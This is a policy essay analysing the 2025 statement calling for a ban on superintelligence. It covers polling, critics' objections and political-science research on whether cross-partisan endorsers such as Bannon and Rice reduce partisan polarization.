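The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Bryson Gillette found that 67% thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. Many people evidently accepted both arguments, so their answers could shift if one became more prominent.

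Neither report breaks down the 64% by party, which would be the most direct evidence on partisan sorting, so the available evidence is only indirect. Bryson Gillette describes the people in the top two rows as ideologically similar to adults overall. Those in the bottom row leaned Republican (47%), and the ambiguous group leaned Democratic (44%).

The difference may have been small. If 40% of the sample was Republican, then roughly 19% of Republicans were in the bottom row, compared with 14% of everyone else. Even that gap is uncertain, because the bottom row contains only about 320 people.

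Democrats and Republicans both ranked heavily regulated development first among the approaches they supported. Democrats put pharmaceutical-style regulation second and software-style regulation third, while Republicans reversed the two. This difference may be a weaker form of the disagreement over policy tools among state legislators. Asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five adults chose nobody, as did 29% of conservatives and 31% of Republican women, which is awkward for a list that relies on eminent scientists.

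### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House earlier that year, called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to Zvi's account of the exchange, Ball's main complaint was about enforcement. Ball argued that if only some countries stopped, others would build superintelligence anyway, and that stopping everyone would take a global body with enormous power, which he considered worse. He said a text that spelled this out "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

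Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that governments can enforce child labour laws far more easily. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a vague statement of intent lets people see how many others care before they work out specific plans. In the interview with The World, Tegmark also pointed to human cloning, which could have been very profitable, but scientists and the public came to find it repugnant and governments eventually banned it. However, no large industry depended on human cloning when the bans came, whereas some of the world's richest companies were already racing to build advanced AI.

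These replies make a reasonable case for signing a vague statement. They don't answer Ball's question about what enforcement would involve.

Ball also disliked the two conditions for lifting the ban. He said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he could not see how research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the drafters added the conditions to appeal to people like Ball. Zvi doubts that Ball would have kept quiet, but the exchange still shows how hard it is to guess which wording will widen a coalition. A commenter on Zvi's post thought that no technology had ever met both conditions, so the ban might never end.

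Signers interpreted the text differently. Russell, the computer scientist, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Many headline writers, and presumably many signers, understood it as a ban. A reader who had signed told Zvi that it should also have covered human-level AI, because adding more hardware to such a system would make it superhuman.

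Other critics think the statement addresses the wrong subject. Harrison Dupré objected that it assumes superintelligence is achievable, which some experts doubted in 2025, and overlooks the harm existing AI already does through misinformation, non-consensual pornography and mental health crises. The extinction statement had drawn the same criticism. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who wanted people to worry about the harms companies were causing "in the name of 'A.I.'" rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

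The institute's preamble partly meets this objection by listing lost liberties and economic obsolescence among its concerns. Gordon-Levitt went further in the note he added to his signature, complaining about AI that grooms children. But the proposed ban would not cover harmful chatbots that fall short of superintelligence. This probably makes the statement less attractive to progressives who campaign on AI's present harms, and may help to explain why it has few signatories from the left.

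Readers may also fairly ask why a prince's or an actor's opinion about a technical danger should matter. Tegmark told The World that everybody needs a say in whether to create something smarter than humanity, and that the decision should not be left to "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco". On this view, celebrities sign as members of the public, and the condition about scientific consensus leaves the technical judgement to experts. The position is coherent, but press coverage obscured it by featuring the celebrities most prominently.

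Some people on the left may refuse to appear beside Bannon, and some on the right beside Rice. The institute treats the pairing as a selling point and asked in its newsletter who would have predicted it. Ball, Krishnan and Harrison Dupré all attacked the statement's content, not its mix of signers. This is weak evidence that the pairing put no one off, because the list doesn't show who quietly declined to sign. According to Gizmodo, the institute published comments alongside the statement from non-signers of a different kind, namely Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sacks and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman.

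## How could a mixed list of names change partisan opinion?

Suppose a Republican with no settled view on superintelligence reads that Steve Bannon wants to ban it. The reader may simply follow Bannon. The signature could also change what the reader believes about AI, or about what other Republicans think. Or it might not affect the reader but make it easier for the reader's senator to back a ban. These effects depend on different assumptions, so a list can produce one without the others.

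### A cue from one's own side

Following someone you trust can be a sensible way to decide. The political scientist Arthur Lupia ran an exit poll on five competing insurance measures in California to see whether poorly informed voters could use endorsements to vote the way better-informed voters did. He concluded that voters can choose competently without knowing the details.

Lupia and his colleague Mathew McCubbins also worked out when a listener should believe a speaker (Lupia 2004, *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*). In their model, a speaker who may be lying tells a listener that one of two options is better or worse than the other. The listener doesn't know whether the speaker shares their interests or knows anything about the subject. If nothing else keeps the speaker honest, the listener should follow the advice only if they think the speaker more likely than not shares their interests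 and has some chance of knowing the answer. A penalty for lying, a chance that somebody will check, or a visible sacrifice made in order to speak can make up for doubts about the speaker.

Lupia and McCubbins tested this in a telephone survey of 1,464 people. Some respondents heard that the conservative talk show host Rush Limbaugh supported or opposed spending money on more prisons. Others heard the same about the liberal host Phil Donahue, and a fifth of the sample heard no name. The interviewers also asked how much the host knew about the subject and how often the respondent agreed with him. Lupia concluded that a host's influence depended on whether respondents thought he was knowledgeable and trusted him, and that shared ideology had its effect through those judgments.

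Many Trump supporters probably think Bannon shares their interests, but few are likely to think he knows much about controlling an AI system. They probably accept that Geoffrey Hinton has that knowledge but doubt that he shares their interests. A list with both names might persuade them if they trust Bannon's motives and assume he has listened to Hinton. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, quoted in Econlib (2012), says people feel safe considering evidence once "a knowledgeable member of their cultural community" accepts it. But Kahan means one person with both qualities, and it's unclear whether readers would respond the same way to two signers who each have one.

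The effect can also fail if someone the reader trusts more disagrees with the signers. In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies urged the president to have AI systems vetted before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the signers as a faction of Trump's base at odds with the White House, where the prevailing view favoured light regulation. Republicans who rely on cues then have to choose between Bannon and Trump, and most will presumably side with Trump.

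### The information in an unexpected endorsement

A reader can also learn from an endorser they don't like or trust. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled how a rational decision-maker uses imperfect advice, and showed that seeking out biased sources can be reasonable. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy. A leader learns little when a hawkish adviser recommends war, but the same adviser's opposition to war is a stronger warning than a neutral adviser could give.

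Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much an endorsement should matter. It is easiest to use with odds. Someone who thinks a claim is 40% likely to be true gives it odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. After an endorsement, the new odds are:

old odds × (chance of the endorsement if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a reader gives a 40% chance to the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence.

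| Endorser | Signs if the claim is true | Signs if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief after a signature | Reader's belief after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent of most regulation | 30% | 10% | 3 | 67% | 34% |
| Neutral expert | 60% | 30% | 2 | 57% | 28% |
| Habitual critic of technology firms | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 47% | 25% |

The opponent of regulation is three times as likely to sign if the claim is true than if it is false, so that signature raises the claim's probability from 40% to 67%. The habitual critic would probably have signed either way, so that signature raises it only to 47%. The reader would learn much more from the critic's refusal to sign.

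A surprising signature isn't necessarily evidence that a petition's claims are true. Suppose a pop star has a 2% chance of signing any petition, whether or not its claims are true. The signature would be very surprising, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so it shouldn't change the reader's opinion of the claims.

Bannon looks more like the habitual critic. The Intercept's *Steve Bannon Wants Facebook and Google Regulated Like Utilities* (2017) reported, citing three people who had spoken to him, that he wanted the government to regulate the two companies much as it does water or electricity suppliers. He was then working in the White House and also telling people he wanted a higher top rate of income tax. Semafor noted that he had signalled growing unease about AI before he signed the 2025 statement. His signature shows how far his concern had gone, since a ban goes well beyond utility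 regulation. But a reader who knew his record should have learned little from it about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

A reader who knew Bannon only as a Trump loyalist might reasonably have been more surprised by his signature, so the same name can have a high likelihood ratio for one Republican and a ratio close to 1 for another. Unfortunately for campaigners, people who don't know Bannon's views on technology probably follow politics less closely, so they are less likely to hear about it.

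Long lists also carry less information than their length suggests. Two endorsers who decided independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would together raise a 40% belief to 86%. If the second signed only because the first had, the belief should rise only to 67%. Readers also don't know how many people declined to sign.

### Surprising validators

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term *surprising validators* in the Benton Institute commentary *Breaking Up the Echo*, for people whose support for a view is unexpected and hard to dismiss. He wrote that people are most likely to believe a source they identify with or already largely agree with. They may then think, "if someone like that disagrees with me, maybe I had better rethink." His validator therefore has to be both unexpected and someone the audience identifies with, while Calvert's biased adviser only has to be unexpected.

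Sunstein wants such people because information alone can polarize an audience. *Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2014) cites an experiment on nanotechnology, which was then unfamiliar to most Americans. When researchers told people only that it involved very small particles, 61% of free-market supporters and 61% of egalitarians thought its benefits outweighed its risks. After reading balanced information that mentioned no party, 86% of the free-market supporters thought so, but only 23% of the egalitarians did. A campaign that only explained superintelligence to everyone could have a similar result.

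Glaeser and Sunstein show mathematically how this can happen even if everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose a politician denies taking bribes. Supporters believe the denial, but critics become more suspicious because they think a guilty politician would be especially keen to issue one. The denial pushes the two groups apart because they disagree about the politician's motives. If a longtime critic of the politician says the charges are baseless, sceptics no longer have that reason for suspicion. In their model, the critic's statement can't make sceptics more sceptical, though it may influence supporters less than the politician's own denial. They also cite a few experiments in which converts and unlikely advocates were more persuasive than predictable ones.

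A signatory's personal motive may affect how persuasive their support is. In The Japan Times' *Why well-informed people are also close-minded* (2013), Sunstein discusses Rob Portman, a Republican senator who came out in support of same-sex marriage and has a gay son. Sunstein wonders whether knowing about the son made Portman's message stronger or weaker. Calvert's reasoning implies that it should be weaker, since a father might change his mind for his son's sake whatever the merits of the policy. Lupia's reasoning implies that it might be stronger, because Portman knew more about the subject than most senators. Bannon's long quarrel with Silicon Valley could weaken his message but not strengthen it, since it gives him a motive without making him an expert.

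By this reasoning, the 2025 statement would have gained more from one prominent opponent of business regulation signing it than from several more critics of technology companies. Even that signature would not persuade everyone. Sunstein told Harvard Law School's *Common Threat* that people who are really committed to a view won't respond to alternatives, but that views on many questions are not so entrenched. Most voters' views on superintelligence are probably not yet entrenched.

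### A changed belief about one's own party

People often hide an opinion because they expect disapproval. Sunstein, discussing the economist Timur Kuran's work on this, recalls people who told him they had never liked diversity programmes but had felt unable to say so. When enough people hide a view, everyone can misjudge how common it is. In Carnegie Council's *How Change Happens* (2019), Sunstein described a study of young men in Saudi Arabia, where custom lets husbands decide whether their wives take jobs. The men had no objection to wives working, but thought most other young men did.

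A Republican who privately worries about AI may believe that other Republicans don't. Seeing Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the list could correct that belief, and that person might then speak up without having changed their mind about AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute hoped for something similar, saying that people did not feel free to state their concerns.

This works only if Republicans underestimate each other's concern and treat the signers as evidence of what their party thinks. Two broadcasters are poor evidence of what tens of millions of voters think. Glaeser and Sunstein describe a 2003 experiment in which conservatives came to favour a generous welfare policy after the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen told them that 90% of House Republicans supported it. The superintelligence list can't support a claim like that, and a careful reader might notice how few serving Republicans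 it contains.

A poll broken down by party would correct the mistake more directly. In *Social Influences on Policy Preferences*, Sunstein (2016) found that learning what the majority thinks can considerably shift people's support for a policy. It had little effect on people whose views were already firm, and some might react against the majority. So campaigners who use polls this way should do so before Republicans make up their minds.

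### An issue that neither party owns

Voters can follow their party on AI only if they know where it stands, and a mixed list may make that harder to tell. Unlike the other effects on voters, this one doesn't require anyone to become more worried about AI or to like any of the signers. A Republican who sees both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice on the list might still oppose a ban, but not because it looked like a Democratic idea.

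A mixed list can only work while the parties haven't taken clear positions, and only if people notice names from both sides. Even a carefully balanced group may not keep the issue neutral for long. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* describes the 2024 House task force on AI, whose 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats all endorsed its 85 recommendations. Interest in AI then grew enormously, and when NOTUS later surveyed members, it found their views strikingly partisan.

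AI risk could also become identified with the campaigners themselves. In *The Flood*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that when only a few organisations work on AI safety, opponents have an easy target and can raise money and run advertisements against those organisations, whoever signs their lists. He recommends funding many separate groups that can speak to different political camps, even if those groups sometimes fight each other. The superintelligence statement had hundreds of prominent signers but only one organiser, so it did little to solve this problem.

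### Cover for politicians

A mixed list gives political cover only if some legislators already want to restrain AI companies but hold back because they fear attack. Their likely attackers must also respect the signers. A conservative talk show host might go easier on a senator who agrees with Beck, but a rival backed by the president probably wouldn't.

*Congressional Approval and Party Brands in the U.S. Congress* explains that a majority party seeks the minority's support to show voters that its bills are moderate, while the minority demands compromise in return. A mixed list might give the majority an easier way to look moderate, but it doesn't supply any of the minority's votes.

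Research on lobbying offers some evidence that officials respond to mixed coalitions. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, argues that a coalition of different interests shows policymakers that support is broad, but that such coalitions are harder to hold together. Across 50 issues in five European countries, the study found that diverse coalitions did better than uniform ones when an issue had a lot of public attention, and worse when it had little. This suggests that a mixed coalition is most useful once an issue is prominent.

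However, "diverse" there means different kinds of interest group, such as businesses and unions, rather than different parties. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined both kinds of diversity in joint comments on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of varied organisations, but did not favour those from bipartisan coalitions. Agency officials don't face primaries, so they need less political cover than legislators do. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a left–right pairing alone impresses officials.

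Fear of an advertising campaign can also outweigh whatever protection the names give a legislator. Leicht says heavy political spending on AI in 2026 led some candidates to avoid the subject and encouraged congressional leaders to tell members not to take a stand.

### How a mixed list can misfire

A disliked endorser can lower support for a proposal. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) explains a related puzzle, in which voters like a favored candidate more after hearing bad things about them. It shows that a rational voter can react this way if they distrust the source. In terms of Bayes' rule, the criticism then has a likelihood ratio below 1.

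Imagine a Democrat who gives the ban a 40% chance of being a good idea. Rice's support makes it somewhat more likely to be one in this reader's eyes, with a ratio of 1.5, while Bannon's counts against it, with a ratio of 0.5. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Names the Democrat notices | Belief that the ban is a good idea |
| --- | --- |
| Rice only | 50% |
| Rice and Bannon | 33% |
| Bannon only | 25% |

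The list works best here if each side notices only its own signatories, and worst if each side notices only the other's. Partisan media could produce either result. A conservative outlet that supported the list would lead with Bannon, and one that opposed it might lead with Rice. In October 2025 the general press often named Bannon in headlines and never named Rice. A Democrat who read only headlines could therefore have noticed only Bannon, which is the worst case in the table.

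Readers may also decide that the signer from their own side isn't typical of it. Associations Now's *Why Even-Handedness Isn't Always an Asset* (2012) quotes Sunstein's advice to find sources that people can't easily dismiss as biased, confused, self-interested or mistaken. Republicans who dislike a ban can say that Bannon has a grudge against technology companies or speaks for a faction, and Democrats on the left can say that Rice represents a foreign-policy establishment they never trusted.

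Readers learn more from an endorsement that breaks with what the signer's side usually thinks. But the sharper the break, the more easily they can conclude that the signer no longer belongs to that side. Poynter's *How balanced news increases polarization* quotes Sunstein saying that turncoats "can be immensely persuasive", but loyal partisans also often disown them. The safest choice is probably someone whose loyalty on other issues nobody doubts and who has no history of complaining about the industry. Those traits make such people hard to recruit and would make their signatures valuable.

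### The case for keeping quiet

Some strategists think publicity itself causes party conflict. In their 2021 Slow Boring essay *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*, Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon argued that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't watching. Their examples, which few voters heard much about, include a rewrite of federal schools policy, a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics, and a 2020 law against money laundering through shell companies.

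Their explanation, like Frances Lee's, starts with the president. Votes for members of Congress now closely track how people feel about the president, so members of the other party hurt their own electoral prospects when they help pass a famous law. Their primary voters may also punish them for it. An obscure law brings the president little credit, so members of the other party can support it safely.

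Yglesias and Bazelon agree with coalition-builders that advocates should find supporters across the political spectrum and avoid presenting a policy as one party's win, but they disagree about seeking publicity. They would rather have advocates brief congressional staff and help interested members draft bills, and they suspect that campaign groups seek publicity partly to show funders that they are making progress. On this theory, the publicity that a prince and a pop star bring to a list is a reason to leave them off.

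But the causation might run the other way, with uncontroversial bills getting less coverage because there is nothing to fight about. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* makes this objection and points to the 2021 infrastructure law, which passed the Senate with votes from both parties after months of press attention. Yglesias and Bazelon had cited the fight over infrastructure as an example of how attention made bipartisan agreement harder.

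Quiet lawmaking also favours groups that already have access to policymakers. *Frankenstein's Bills*, a thesis that draws on the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's work, describes how policymakers can accommodate organised interests with little risk of losing votes when voters aren't paying attention. AI companies have plenty of lobbyists, so campaigners who forgo publicity lose one of their few advantages over the companies.

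Leicht's *Seductive Salience* applies a more limited version of the strategy to AI. He thinks that once an aspect of AI becomes prominent, policy on it starts to depend on things like inflation and general anger at big companies. That may be acceptable when the aim is to block something, since opponents only have to agree that they dislike it. Rules for the most advanced AI systems need more precision, so he wants experts and politicians to work on them away from public attention for as long as possible. He is troubled by the objection that this delays the public's say, but answers that elected representatives may reasonably try to find a solution before voters judge it.

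He also concedes that "you can't fight salience", and a good deal of evidence supports campaigners who favour publicity. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* cited spreading protests against data centres as one sign that the issue had become much more prominent within six months. A Democratic consultant told NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* that ambitious politicians seek out any technology in the news. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Public First Action, an advocacy group tied to separate Republican, Democratic and bipartisan campaign funds, wanted to make AI a standard topic in the 2026 elections. Even if every AI safety group stayed quiet, politicians, protesters and companies would keep talking about AI, and the groups would have no say in how the public first heard about the issue, or from which party.

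Some campaigners want to draw more attention to AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that public worry about everyday harms can create demand for rules that also reduce larger risks. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This is a problem for a mixed list about superintelligence, because the arguments most likely to mobilise people are also closer to subjects on which the parties already disagree.

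However, an issue can be prominent in Washington without mattering much to voters. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that Americans widely dislike AI but rank it far below issues such as the economy. If so, members of Congress may be able to compromise on technical questions without giving the president a victory that voters would notice, even while AI is constantly in the news.

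Publicity and quiet work can also help each other. In September 2026 Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, was privately negotiating an AI safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*, the talks came about largely because of the very public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. People close to the talks thought the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterms.

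## Does joint endorsement by both parties narrow the partisan gap?

Joint endorsement probably narrows the partisan gap compared with the outcome campaigners fear most, in which Democrats take up an issue and Republicans fight them over it. It is harder to say whether it works better than no endorsement, because the largest experiment on joint endorsement of a policy had no group that read about the policy without a sponsor. That comparison matters for superintelligence because the parties have not yet clearly taken sides, so having no endorsements is a realistic alternative to a list of signatories from both parties.

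Support from both parties can also mean either a *consensus*, in which the parties as a whole agree, or *cross-partisan* support, in which some members of each party back a policy and others don't. Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook compared the two in a 2014 survey experiment on an energy law. Cross-partisan support weakened people's tendency to reason from party loyalty, but consensus support did not. This may be because a consensus still gives people a party line to follow, while people whose own party is split have to consider the law itself.

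Bannon and Rice are a cross-partisan pair. If the result carries over to AI, the shortage of serving politicians on the superintelligence list may matter less to voters than to legislators. But getting people to rely less on their party doesn't guarantee more support for a ban, since they may judge it for themselves and dislike it.

### Coalitions, experts and the missing comparison

The broadest evidence comes from the pandemic. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports an August 2020 survey of 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent read either a plan that put public health first, with an 18-month lockdown, or one that put economic recovery first, with fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown. The researchers randomly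 attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. Respondents then rated the plan and four parts of it, such as contact tracing, from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support).

In every country, people liked a plan better when their own side's politicians proposed it. Flores and colleagues conclude that proposals from either side's politicians polarized opinion, while those from coalitions and experts prevented this and won broader support. They estimate this "depolarizing effect" at a modest 0.20 points on the seven-point scale. It was larger in Sweden, at 0.37 points, probably because party labels divided Swedes more. The United States was not unusually polarized, which is some reason to think the American results below would hold elsewhere.

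The figure of 0.20 combines coalitions with experts, so it doesn't show the effect of a coalition alone, which matters to anyone choosing between a list of scientists and a list of political opposites. In a University of Colorado Boulder release about the study, Flores recommended scientific sources that people don't see as political and advised keeping prominent politicians "out of the spotlight". By that advice, the 2023 extinction statement, signed by scientists and executives, was a better model than the 2025 statement. But she and her colleagues also warn that trust in experts has begun to erode among conservatives worldwide.

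The bigger problem is that the study didn't test a plan with no named sponsor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that liberals and conservatives would be 0.5 points apart on a plan with no named sponsor, 1.0 apart when one side's politicians proposed it, and 0.7 apart when a coalition did. The study would compare only the last two and suggest that the coalition reduced polarization, even though mentioning politicians at all had widened the gap. Its results therefore don't rule out that strategists who prefer to keep quiet are right.

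In October and November 2020, the researchers surveyed 2,463 of the American respondents again, this time about the international distribution of vaccines. Some read a policy of supplying Americans first, and others read a policy of sharing doses among countries in proportion to population. The same pattern appeared, though the follow-up did not test it on a new sample.

*A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examines a case outside the laboratory, the response of Canadian politicians and the public to COVID-19, and argues that polarization "can only be avoided if elites send signals of consensus". However, politicians find it easier to agree when their voters already do, so it is hard to tell from one country whether the public followed the politicians or the politicians followed the public.

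### The same policy with a different sponsor

Two American studies measured the damage from partisan conflict, which a coalition might prevent, but neither tested a joint endorsement.

*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports the larger set of published numbers, from a 2014 survey of 1,056 Americans. Respondents read about a plan to put a price on carbon emissions and rated their support from −3 to +3. Half the plans came from House Democrats, with Republicans opposed, and half came from Republicans, with Democrats opposed. The averages in the last column assume equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

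| Sponsor | Democrats' support | Republicans' support | Partisan gap | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats, with Republicans opposed | 1.45 | −0.07 | 1.52 | 0.69 |
| Republicans, with Democrats opposed | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

Changing the sponsor cut the gap by almost nine-tenths, while average support hardly moved.

The gap in the bottom row is narrow partly because Democrats' support was 0.60 points lower when Republicans proposed the plan, while Republicans' support was 0.74 points higher. Both groups were also more willing to act for their own party's plan. Among Democrats, 43% would email their member of Congress in support of a Democratic plan, compared with 30% for a Republican one. Among Republicans, 30% would do so for a Republican plan and 22% for a Democratic one. A Republican legislator deciding whether to back a Democratic bill would therefore hear mostly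 from Democrats.

Van Boven and colleagues also varied the plan. Some respondents read about cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. Democratic politicians had championed that approach. Others read about a carbon tax whose revenue would pay for cuts in other taxes, an idea popular with some conservative thinkers. Supporters of both parties slightly preferred the tax, and the preference was no stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. State legislators surveyed about AI, by contrast, divided sharply over policy tools. Legislators, unlike most voters, probably know which party favors which tools without being told.

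Respondents also overestimated how much each party would dislike the other's plan. They guessed that Republicans would rate a Democratic plan at −0.82 (the actual rating was −0.07) and that Democrats would rate a Republican plan at −0.05 (the actual rating was 0.85). A statistical analysis suggested that a plan's sponsor influenced people largely by changing what they thought others in their own party believed. Robert Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, told the researchers about a similar experience. When he spoke about climate change at a House Republican conference in Utah, nobody asked a question, but people told him in private that something had to be done.

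This fits the hope that a list can make people feel safer about stating a view they already hold. The statistical evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on sponsors, because the researchers randomly assigned sponsors but not beliefs about fellow partisans. Someone who likes a plan may assume that others in the party like it too.

### A real ballot measure with real endorsers

In an invented scenario, respondents may follow a party label because they have nothing else to go on. Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018), in *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, therefore used an upcoming ballot measure, Initiative 732, which in 2016 made Washington the first American state to vote on a carbon tax. They showed 504 prospective voters genuine endorsements, then ran a similar preregistered experiment on 1,178 people. According to a release on ScienceBlog, respondents read language from the measure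 and learned about Democrats or Republicans who actually supported or opposed it.

Democrats favoured the tax more than Republicans did in every version. The gap was wider when respondents read that Democrats endorsed it and Republicans opposed it than when they read the reverse. People who believed in climate change showed this effect too. The partisan gap was also wider among people who knew more about the policy, as Zaller's model predicts when leaders disagree. This should discourage campaigners who hope that a better-informed public will be less partisan about AI.

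Because all the endorsements were genuine, they also show that Initiative 732 had supporters and opponents in both parties. It still lost, in one of the most liberal states in the country. Climate XChange's *It's Ideology, Stupid* (2019) gives the yes vote as 40.8%.

The mixed endorsements evidently didn't stop people from voting along ideological lines. Washington voters rejected a carbon tax again in 2018, and *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2023) compared precincts across the two votes. A precinct's ideology, measured by its votes on other initiatives, accounted for 90% of the variation in support for the taxes. Nobody knows how the vote would have divided if every Republican politician had opposed the tax, so the endorsements may still have helped a little. The researchers also found that fear of higher energy bills, which no endorsement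 could have lowered, explained part of the average voter's opposition.

Climate XChange, presenting an earlier version of the same research, warns that surveys are a limited guide to how people vote. This applies to every experiment here, because survey respondents are shown the endorsement, while voters may never see it and may hear much more from the other side's advertising.

### Does the other party's endorsement matter?

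Two newer experiments separated the influence of people's own party from that of the other party. In *Do People Value Bipartisan Messages?*, presented at a 2025 European political science conference, Lacy asked Americans about the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries natural gas. Every respondent read the positions of Trump and Biden, with Kamala Harris replacing Biden in the later experiment. The two leaders were both in favour, both against, or split one way or the other, so Lacy could hold the position of a respondent's own party constant and change only the other party's.

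In the first experiment, Republicans followed Trump whether or not Biden agreed with him, and Democrats likewise followed Biden regardless of Trump's position. Independents approved of the pipeline more when both leaders backed it. Lacy concludes that partisans neither value bipartisan messages nor turn against a policy because the other party likes it.

This implies that a Democrat who sees Bannon's name on a list may not be put off by it, contrary to the fear that a disliked endorser drives people away. Bannon's name would help reach Republicans and Rice's would help reach Democrats, but showing that the two agree would have no additional effect on either group.

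Not everyone reacts like Lacy's respondents. Inglis said that in his first years in Congress he dismissed climate change without looking into the science: "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it". Gore was a prominent Democrat who made climate change a personal cause for years, while few people knew Biden's position on one pipeline. An opponent's support may become a reason to object only after that sort of repetition.

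Lacy's result makes it possible to estimate how a joint endorsement would have affected ratings of the carbon plans that Van Boven and colleagues tested. If people respond only to their own party's position, Democrats would rate a plan backed by both parties at 1.45 and Republicans would rate it at 0.67, a gap of 0.78 points. The average rating would be about 1.06.

That is half the gap that appeared when Democrats proposed the plan alone, and it comes with much higher support. But it is about four times the gap that appeared when Republicans proposed the plan over Democratic objections. Joint endorsement would therefore win the most support without producing the smallest gap. A campaign that cared only about the gap would want Republicans to lead and Democrats to object, and few campaigners would call that a success. (The estimate borrows a result about presidents and a pipeline and applies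 it to House members and carbon prices, so the exact figures deserve little weight.)

If joint endorsement persuades only independents, as Lacy's first experiment suggests, a demand can gain national support without changing the partisan gap.

### A gap can shrink because one side gives up

An experiment without endorsers gives the clearest example of a bad way to close the partisan gap. *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding something for conservatives to a climate policy would win them over. In August and September 2021, the researchers asked 2,521 American adults, half of them liberal and half conservative, about four policies for cutting carbon emissions, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity requirement. A control group saw the policies alone, and each of the other groups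 saw every policy paired with one addition.

Support ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The table leaves out people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

| Addition to the climate policy | Liberals' support | Conservatives' support | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Pause on new environmental regulations | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
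| Better roads, bridges and railways | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Social justice measures | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Adding a pause on regulations to the climate policy halved the gap between liberals and conservatives, almost entirely because liberals' support fell. Conservatives' support barely changed, and support across the whole sample fell by 0.08. Even "somewhat conservative" respondents, who might have seemed the easiest to win over, liked the package less than the climate policy alone. Adding social justice measures instead reduced support among conservatives without raising it among liberals, although the resulting change in the gap was not quite statistically significant.

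Marshall and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to the part of a package they dislike than to the part they like. An earlier experiment they cite, however, found that adding progressive economic policies raised Democrats' support for climate action without reducing Republicans'. In Marshall and colleagues' own data, economic redistribution had no clear effect on support from either side.

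These respondents saw no party labels, so the experiment tests how people react to the content of a deal, not to who endorses it. A one-sentence statement avoids the problem because it has almost no content. The risk would come later, when allies trade concessions over a bill. Suppose the sponsors of a ban on superintelligence offered to lift other rules on AI companies in return for Republican votes. Democratic voters might support the bill less, and a poll would show a narrower partisan gap even though the bill had lost support.

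### Agreement on policy and dislike of the other party

Agreeing about a policy does not necessarily make people like each other more. Huddy and Yair's experiments used a mock news story about Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell, then the top Democrat and Republican in the Senate. In the story, the two met in a Washington restaurant and either laughed and hugged or argued loudly and swore. Some versions also reported a deal on Trump's border wall and on protection for immigrants who had arrived as children.

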